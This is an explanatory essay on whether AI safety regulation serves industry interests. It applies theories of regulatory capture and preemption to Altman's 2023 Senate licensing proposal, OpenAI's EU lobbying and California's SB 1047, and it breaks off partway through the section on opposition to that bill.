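# Does AI safety regulation serve industry interests? Regulatory capture and the dispute over federal and state AI rules

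## What regulatory capture and preemption mean

AI safety regulation means laws that would require companies to test their most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, report what they find, and let outsiders check the work. Much of it is still only proposed. The US debate over it centers on regulatory capture and preemption, two ideas that are older than AI. Regulatory capture is regulation made or steered to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law, and it matters here because several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not yet passed a general one.

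The leading developers Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for some of these rules. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, described them as pleading for limits at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that giants can afford such rules and startups cannot. Critics on the left have nearly the opposite objection. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), Brian Merchant called a bill that Anthropic was reportedly showing to lawmakers "a bad joke". According to the account he quoted, the government could block a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very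 Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply it.

Critics accuse the same companies of wanting both too much regulation and too little. Both accusations can be true, since a rule could be costly enough to burden a startup but too weak to constrain a large company. But they need different evidence, and the theory both sides invoke sets a stricter standard than people usually apply.

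### The theory and its standard example

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their advantage. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with him ever since. Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He argued that industries have four main uses for this power: to get cash subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, act against substitute products, and fix prices.

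Established firms often benefit more from control over entry than from cash subsidies. Stigler's example was oil import quotas, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas the quotas kept the gains among existing refiners. Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because voting on each issue separately would be far too burdensome, so they give their representatives wide discretion.

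Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. This limit fits poorly with the common reading of his theory, in which the biggest firms write rules against the small ones.

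Stigler's best-known example of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. He noted that the board had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) since its creation. The columnist Erick Erickson opened *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), his attack on Anthropic, with the same fact and asserted that the airlines had captured the board.

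The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) only partly fits the idea of a captured agency. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board in 1975, after it had drawn up guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter fares. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, the CAB responded by setting up a review committee, which recommended deregulation. The same year, the Ford administration asked Congress for rules that would protect consumers instead of the industry, according to papers held by the Ford Library. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 then ended the board's control over routes and fares (Library of Congress, 2022). An agency wholly controlled by the industry would be unlikely to advise Congress to dismantle its own powers. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) write that the CAB probably comes closer than any other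 American case to full proof of capture, but that proof of the airlines' deliberate part in it "remains elusive".

Stigler's account leaves open how a law that serves private interests gets through a public legislature. Bruce Yandle offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drink does harm. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell alcohol when people cannot buy it legally. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, the bootleggers profit, and regulators are content because a simple closing law is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude." It explains why some laws pass but does not address whether drinking on Sundays does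 harm. It also fits AI imperfectly, because the heads of some AI companies say they believe their own product could do harm, and no one in Yandle's story is both a bootlegger and a Baptist.

A firm may even want a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They pictured one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors, which take the price as given. A mandatory product standard, say, raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The fringe sells less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols the condition is

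ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, ΔAC the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, σ the dominant firm's market share, ε the responsiveness of buyers to price and εₛ the responsiveness of the fringe's supply. Take a dominant firm with half the market, ε of 0.5 and εₛ of 1. The bracket comes to 2, so the rule must add more than twice as much to the rivals' marginal cost as to the firm's own average cost. If buyers are more ready to walk away, with ε at 2, the ratio rises to five.

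In his complaint, Sacks described audits and similar duties as fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb. A fixed cost does not change with output, so it does not affect marginal cost, and the formula above does not apply. It instead hurts rivals by raising average costs until some small firms leave the market and others never enter, an effect Salop and Scheffman also mention. Anyone who makes the fixed-cost argument about AI therefore needs to point to companies that left, or that would have started and did not. The model also assumes a single dominant firm, which only loosely fits an industry in which several very large developers compete.

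### What it takes to prove capture

David Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, described capture as a much-abused idea and asked for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss tried to provide it. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, through the intent and action of the industry itself. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

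- give an account of what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

This is a high bar, and they concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. Companies seldom write down that they are working against the public, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that it did not happen. Bills that never became law are also difficult to judge because they have not yet changed policy, so one can at most examine an attempt at capture.

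In practice, most accusations rest on the weaker claim that a company stands to gain. Carpenter and Moss reject this as proof, citing the economist Roger Noll, because every regulation redistributes income and a search for winners will always find some. Their example is a federal limit on cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had met the standard, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, the difficulty of changing any federal rule, or public support for the limit would explain equally well why they stopped asking.

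Historical research has overturned at least one accusation of this kind. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of stations that already had licences. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the episode and found no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper pressure. Every major interest group, from listeners to makers of radio sets, had wanted the same decision.

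A rule that gives large firms an advantage may still be a good rule. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's work, that rules with real health or safety benefits can still reduce competition. Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may be worthwhile, but it is expensive, and established companies can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the market.

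Motive is an equally unreliable guide. A company may sincerely believe that a rule protects the public and also expect to profit from it, and outsiders usually can't tell which mattered more. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a company captures regulation only if it *knowingly* pushes it away from the public interest, so a company that obtains a harmful rule it believed would protect the public has made a mistake rather than committed capture. A rule that a company sought for purely selfish reasons may also leave the public better off than no rule.

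Moss and Carpenter express that last point as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum, η. They call capture strong when B − K − C falls below η, so that the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it altogether, and weak when B − K − C is still at least η. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a minimum of 1, a regulation could lose up to 5 to capture and still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

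Their baseline is having no regulation. That baseline is wrong, or at least incomplete, for judging a federal AI law that voids state laws, because such a law might be clearly better than no regulation and still leave the public worse off than the state laws it removed.

### Four claims in one accusation

People who say safety rules serve the industry may mean any of four things. The first is that the rules shut out rivals, which is Stigler's control of entry applied to AI. Whether a bill could do this depends on whom it covers. Many drafts use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk, while American bills have more often set the threshold at 10²⁶. Legislators like this measure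 because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation. Some laws add a test of revenue or spending.

Erickson warned in The Alpena News that, under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. He assumes that developers must reach the threshold to win approval, but in a typical bill, developers below the threshold have few or no obligations. His concern applies more to startups that hope to cross the threshold later, or to laws that set it low.

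Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise a different problem. Once the parameters are released, the developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or stop people from removing the safeguards. A duty to monitor a model or shut it down may therefore be easy to meet for a company that sells access through its own servers, and impossible for one that gives the parameters away. Safety advocates reply that the missing guardrails are the danger, a point that Ya Libnan set against Sacks's complaint. So an unequal burden alone is ambiguous evidence. The exclusion claim would be stronger if an incumbent had lobbied for a lower threshold, or for duties that mainly burden its rivals when a cheaper safeguard would have worked as well. It would be much weaker if the incumbent had backed an exemption for small developers, or if the companies supposed to profit from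 the bill had fought it.

Critics on the left more often mean that companies offer weak rules to forestall strong ones. Carpenter and Moss call the general phenomenon corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation laxer than legislators intended or the public interest requires, and they believe that most plausible cases in recent decades are of this type. The classic text is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to a railroad president considering whether to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney advised against it. He explained that the federal commission overseeing the railroads satisfied the public demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it could shield the companies from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission,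 but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

The claim that a company backed a weak AI law to forestall a stricter one depends on what the alternative was at the time. The claim looks plausible if the company fought a strict bill and then endorsed a lax one that requires only what it already does. It looks weaker if the new duties go beyond the company's existing practice and carry real penalties, or if the stricter bill never had the votes to pass.

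A company that supports a federal rule may also be supporting the clause that voids state law. Carpenter and Moss offer a precedent from banking. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks, which removed those rules without persuading any state to repeal them. One test is whether a company would back the federal duties without preemption. If it backs them only when preemption is included, it has shown that it values the preemption. The breadth of the clause is also evidence, because if a bill voids state laws on subjects for which it creates no federal duty, the purpose cannot be to replace those laws. Support for state laws in the meantime, or for a federal law that lets states go further, would be evidence on the other side. A preference for one national rule over what the industry usually calls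 a "patchwork" of state laws proves little, because a company may honestly think that complying with many versions of the same duty costs it money and makes nobody safer.

The remaining claim is that companies have influence over the people who test their models and enforce the rules, which can make even sound rules fail. Much AI regulation would rely on independent evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or audit its safety claims. Erickson repeats Sacks's charge that METR, a nonprofit that does such testing, is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. (Sacks also accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, but that charge concerns agreements between competitors and falls under antitrust law.) Financial and personal ties are a reason to look closely. To settle the matter, one would need to know whether the company can choose its evaluator,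 withhold information from it or stop it from publishing, and whether the evaluator's findings in fact favour the company. Findings that embarrassed the company would be evidence against the claim.

Some dependence on industry may be unavoidable. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that regulators of very complex industries need information that only the companies have. These regulators can appear to favour the industry even while they pursue the public interest, and the result may in some cases still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. The legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler form of influence called cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's outlook until they sincerely believe that its agenda is in the public interest.

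### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Courts recognise three kinds of preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act, which freed airlines from regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board, also barred states from enacting laws on airline rates, routes or services, so that they could not replace the federal controls with their own. Courts infer field preemption, even without such a provision, where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as the Supreme Court held in 1983 for the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying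 to achieve.

Congress can let private companies act free of state interference, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, and explained that a valid preemption clause must in substance regulate private parties. The preemption clause in the Airline Deregulation Act met this requirement because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. A federal law that told states to stop regulating AI but gave no rights or duties to private parties would be open to challenge on this ground.

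How much state law an express clause displaces depends on its wording. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. The federal minimum wage works like this, and many states require more. AI legislation now before Congress also includes a floor clause. Ceiling preemption bars states from adding anything stricter on the same matter. The federal meat inspection law forbids state requirements for slaughterhouses that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 a unanimous Supreme Court applied those words to strike down a California law on the handling of pigs that could not walk. The public may lose little protection under a ceiling if the federal rule is strict, but a ceiling amounts to deregulation if the federal rule is nearly empty.

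Most preemption clauses come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal statute leaves in force. A savings clause doesn't always protect the laws it appears to cover. The federal car safety law saved ordinary lawsuits for damages, yet in Geier v. American Honda (2000) the Supreme Court threw out a suit over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints and the suit would have taken that choice away. Product liability is mostly state law, so whether AI companies remain subject to it under a federal AI statute could depend on one savings clause and how courts read it. Erickson complained that Amodei's call for audits didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does, unlike the cost of an audit.

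Even where Congress has not acted, a company can argue that a state law reaches too far beyond the state's borders. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade excessively. The Supreme Court narrowed this argument in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures, even on farms in other states, which supply nearly all the pork Californians eat. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Court ruled against them, holding that a state law that does not discriminate against out-of-state business is not automatically invalid because its practical effects fall mainly elsewhere.

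The justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens on interstate trade against local benefits, and a majority left open challenges based on that balance. But a state AI law that applies to any developer whose model reaches the state's residents is structured much like the pork law. After Ross, a developer that objects only to such a law's reach has a weak case in court and more reason to take its objection to Congress.

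## The 2023 proposal to license advanced AI models

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a government licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, testified alongside him. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The capture accusations of 2023 were largely responses to that plea, and most of them made the exclusion claim that a licence would keep OpenAI's rivals out.

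### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third proposal was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

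In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models above a threshold of capability. This leaves a lot open, because registration requires a company to tell the government what it is building, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission. Altman went further in person. When Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants and asked whether they should need a licence, Altman answered that OpenAI had been calling for this.

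Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and not for the models of the day. He said such systems might take a long time to develop. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define what it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a test of capability, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents.

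Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the licensing threshold would face lighter rules. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and he warned of a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He did not propose exempting small developers completely, because smaller models can also do great harm.

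The exemption only partly counts against the exclusion claim, because it protects a startup only until it tries to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, which is when OpenAI would most want protection from it. Altman expected few companies to get that far anyway, because of the resources required. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether such concentration was dangerous, Altman said that it was, but that it would also leave the government with fewer developers to watch. He added that consumers needed a choice.

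IBM, a much older incumbent, did not join the request. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk and rely on existing regulators. When Graham asked her whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so". However, she allowed that some tools might need a licence, and she later agreed with Booker that a specialised agency was conceivable.

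### How a licence could keep rivals out

Marcus raised regulatory capture by name at the hearing. He feared that the government might only appear to act, while imposing "so much burden that only the big players can do it". He still supported an agency and a safety review before wide release. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more.

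Critics outside Congress made harsher versions of the argument. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, describing AI executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as bootleggers. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. These critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Meta was by then giving away the parameters of its Llama models. Their argument has to be judged on how a licence would work, and a licence could exclude competitors in several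 ways.

The most obvious barrier to entry is cost. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest early case for licensing, suggested that a developer might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Much of that expense would be the same whatever the size of the project. But they also put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, so the effect on competition would depend heavily on which models needed a licence. If compliance cost $2 million, to take an illustrative figure, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $40 million project and 50 percent to that of a $4 million one. A licence required only for the larger project would be unlikely to determine who could enter the market.

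Delay could matter more. OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. If an agency took as long to approve a model, an established company could rely on revenue from its existing products while it waited, but a startup with a single product would have no such income. A new model's lead is also short. Anderljung and colleagues found that rivals commonly reproduced or improved on announced results within one to two years, and Google DeepMind had a stronger model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. If each model needed its own licence, incumbents would face the same wait as newcomers for every new model. If the agency licensed companies instead, an incumbent would need to qualify only once, while a newcomer would have to wait behind earlier applicants. Altman's proposal left open whether licences would apply to models or companies.

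The risk of capture also depends on how much discretion the licensor has. Altman's pass-or-fail tests would leave it relatively little. Marcus preferred a process like drug approval, in which the applicant must persuade outside reviewers that the benefits exceed the harms. A well-connected company has more opportunity to influence that kind of judgment. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, warned that the companies "will run circles around" an agency without its own scientific expertise. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who were qualified. The offer may have been innocent, but an agency that had to find its staff that way would depend from the start on the companies it licensed.

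The exclusion claim is strongest for open-weight models. Nobody can recall them after release, so a cautious licensor would have to be almost certain a model was safe before approving an open release, and might never be certain enough. OpenAI sold access to its best models through its own servers and, as Altman told the Senate, did not distribute their parameters to anyone but Microsoft. Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Altman's assurances to the open-source community covered only models below the threshold. Requiring a licence above it would have suited OpenAI's way of doing business and threatened Meta's, whatever Altman intended.

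### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, two months after the hearing. They were concerned with frontier models, which they defined as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Three features, in their view, make such models hard to regulate in the ordinary way:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users retrain a model or connect it to other software.
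- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards.
- Models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft.

If all of this is true, a fine comes too late, because the harm may already be severe and the people doing it may be criminals or foreign governments beyond the regulator's reach. Governments already require permission in advance for airlines, power generation, drugs and banking. The paper discussed a licence to release a model widely. It also discussed a complementary licence to develop one, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. Approval at the development stage is less common, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register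 and accept inspections.

The paper limited licensing to the riskiest activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It mentioned an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than any model had used by then. Licensing on those terms would not have covered the products that OpenAI and its competitors were selling.

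Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of the exclusion problem. They wrote that requirements must not be overly burdensome for new entrants, and proposed that the government subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. A subsidy would help with the cost of compliance, but would do little about delays or regulators' discretion, and nothing about restrictions on open-weight models. They accepted those restrictions openly, calling open-sourcing an important public good but saying it might be prudent to withhold potentially dangerous models until developers could deploy them safely.

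The paper's authorship is relevant to the accusation because AI company employees helped make the case for rules that might have benefited their employers. Of its 24 authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research lab of Cohere, another AI developer. A ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead contributors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The rest of the authors were mostly at universities and research institutes, and according to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. The companies' involvement is a good reason to read the paper sceptically, but its argument rests on claims about how models behave and spread, which people with no stake in the companies can check.

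Neel Guha and colleagues raised a different objection in their 2023 essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They doubted that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible, and cautioned against adopting them in a hurry. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because an agency that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one will burden every applicant without protecting anyone. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of the premise, saying that the field lacked a robust set of methods for detecting dangerous abilities. In 2023 this was arguably a better reason to delay licensing than the suspicion that OpenAI wanted it.

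### What OpenAI did in Europe, and Altman's reversal

OpenAI's lobbying in the European Union is better evidence of its intentions than Altman's assurances. When he testified, the EU was already writing its AI Act. Some drafts proposed treating general-purpose systems as inherently "high risk", a label that brought strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, showed from documents released by the European Commission that OpenAI had lobbied against this, though a company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals might have welcomed it.

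Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exceptions in employment and education, for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Another request, to be allowed to fix a system quickly without first going through a long official assessment, had a plausible safety purpose.

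The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither the presumption of high risk nor the amendment. It gave developers of large general models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. It is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to this outcome, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. Both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the companies that build the general model. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at the request of policymakers, that the Act had changed a great deal since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

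OpenAI's lobbying and Altman's testimony can be reconciled. The company sent its white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate. The paper concerned products already on sale, while the licence was for much more powerful future systems. Asking for light rules now and strict ones later is coherent, but it is also the position that costs a company least. In the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

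Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now noticed that OpenAI described its safety measures as industry-leading but resisted making them a legal minimum. For a company trying to raise its rivals' costs, a legal minimum set at its own existing practice would be close to ideal, because only its competitors would have to spend money to meet it. The EU was not offering quite this, since the high-risk label required more than OpenAI was already doing, but OpenAI does not appear to have proposed it either. The Commission official who described the 2022 meeting to Perrigo said the company had not explained what good regulation would look like.

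At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could keep a model off the market until it passed safety tests. By his 2023 reasoning, the need for a licence grew with the power of the models, and they had become far more capable since.

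A wish to exclude rivals is the explanation that fits OpenAI's record worst. It fits the 2023 testimony taken alone, especially on open-weight models. But OpenAI had more to fear from competitors in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, so if it had wanted licensing as a barrier, it should have wanted it more by then. A wish to avoid burdens explains more of the record. OpenAI resisted strict rules in 2022 for the products it was selling, supported them in 2023 for products it did not yet have, and opposed them once they might have applied to its next release. On this reading, its support in 2023 committed OpenAI to little, and it earned Altman considerable goodwill in the Senate.

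Altman may also have changed his mind. Marcus, who was no ally of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. By 2025 the White House had turned against AI regulation, and many in Washington saw AI as a race with China. Altman had already raised the concern about China in 2023, when Welch asked about the perils of an agency. Someone who believed in licensing could have concluded that its drawbacks had become too great, but it is unclear from the public record whether Altman did or whether he dropped the idea because it was convenient. Congress has never enacted the licensing scheme, and Altman turned against it within two years, so the proposal was at most an attempt at capture.

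## California's SB 1047 and the companies that opposed it

In February 2024, nine months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and hire auditors, and it would have let the state sue them if they were careless. It did not require a licence. Both houses of the legislature passed it by roughly three to one in late August, over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The opposition of three of the largest AI companies is some evidence against the claim that safety rules serve such companies.

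### What the final bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two computing figures but not the dollar figures, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

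The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

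Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol as written and publish a redacted copy. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it judged that risk itself. From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

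The shutdown requirement covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a Llama model running on someone else's computer. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, which is harder when anyone can alter the parameters.

Under the bill, employees and contractors could report violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. They could also report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Companies could not retaliate against them or use employment contracts to silence them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who accused the company of "recklessly racing" toward its goal, cited these protections as one reason he supported the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying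 So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

The bill would have let the attorney general sue for a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages. Damages for a catastrophe of the size the bill described could have far exceeded the penalties, and the bill voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers.

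### What the August amendments removed

The July version was stricter. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support it and listed the changes it wanted. Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and said it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product, even though its leaders had spent months refining it. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a protocol but let the company decide the contents. The company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

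Wiener accepted part of this in mid-August. The amendments replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and eliminated the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, as Campus Technology reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Some of the division's powers went to an existing agency. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", instead of giving "reasonable assurance", that their models would not cause catastrophes. The amendments also added the $10 million minimum to the rule on fine-tuning.

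Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the change, since the final text kept penalties for imminent threats and let the attorney general seek a court order at any time. The bill also kept several provisions that Anthropic had wanted to remove or relax, such as cloud providers' checks on large customers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had asked to extend to 15 days.

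On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's version. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained that the changes had weakened legal liability but thought the framework was still intact.

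### The case against the bill

Meta had written to Wiener in June. It argued that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta said that this risk would discourage companies from releasing open models. The Markup reported that Google complained California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, although ThePrint attributed a similar remark to Meta.

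The complaint about missing standards had support outside the industry. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, several Democratic members of Congress told the state Assembly's speaker that the standards, benchmarks and tests the bill depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". Anthropic held much the same view and concluded that companies should write their own protocols, which the amended bill largely allowed.

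OpenAI (2024), writing on the same day as Amodei and after the amendments, objected to states regulating frontier models. It argued that the rules must come from the federal government because they affect national security and competition with China. It said federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and states that built their own enforcement bodies would compete for the same few experts. OpenAI also warned of a patchwork of state laws and of companies leaving California. It would have left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

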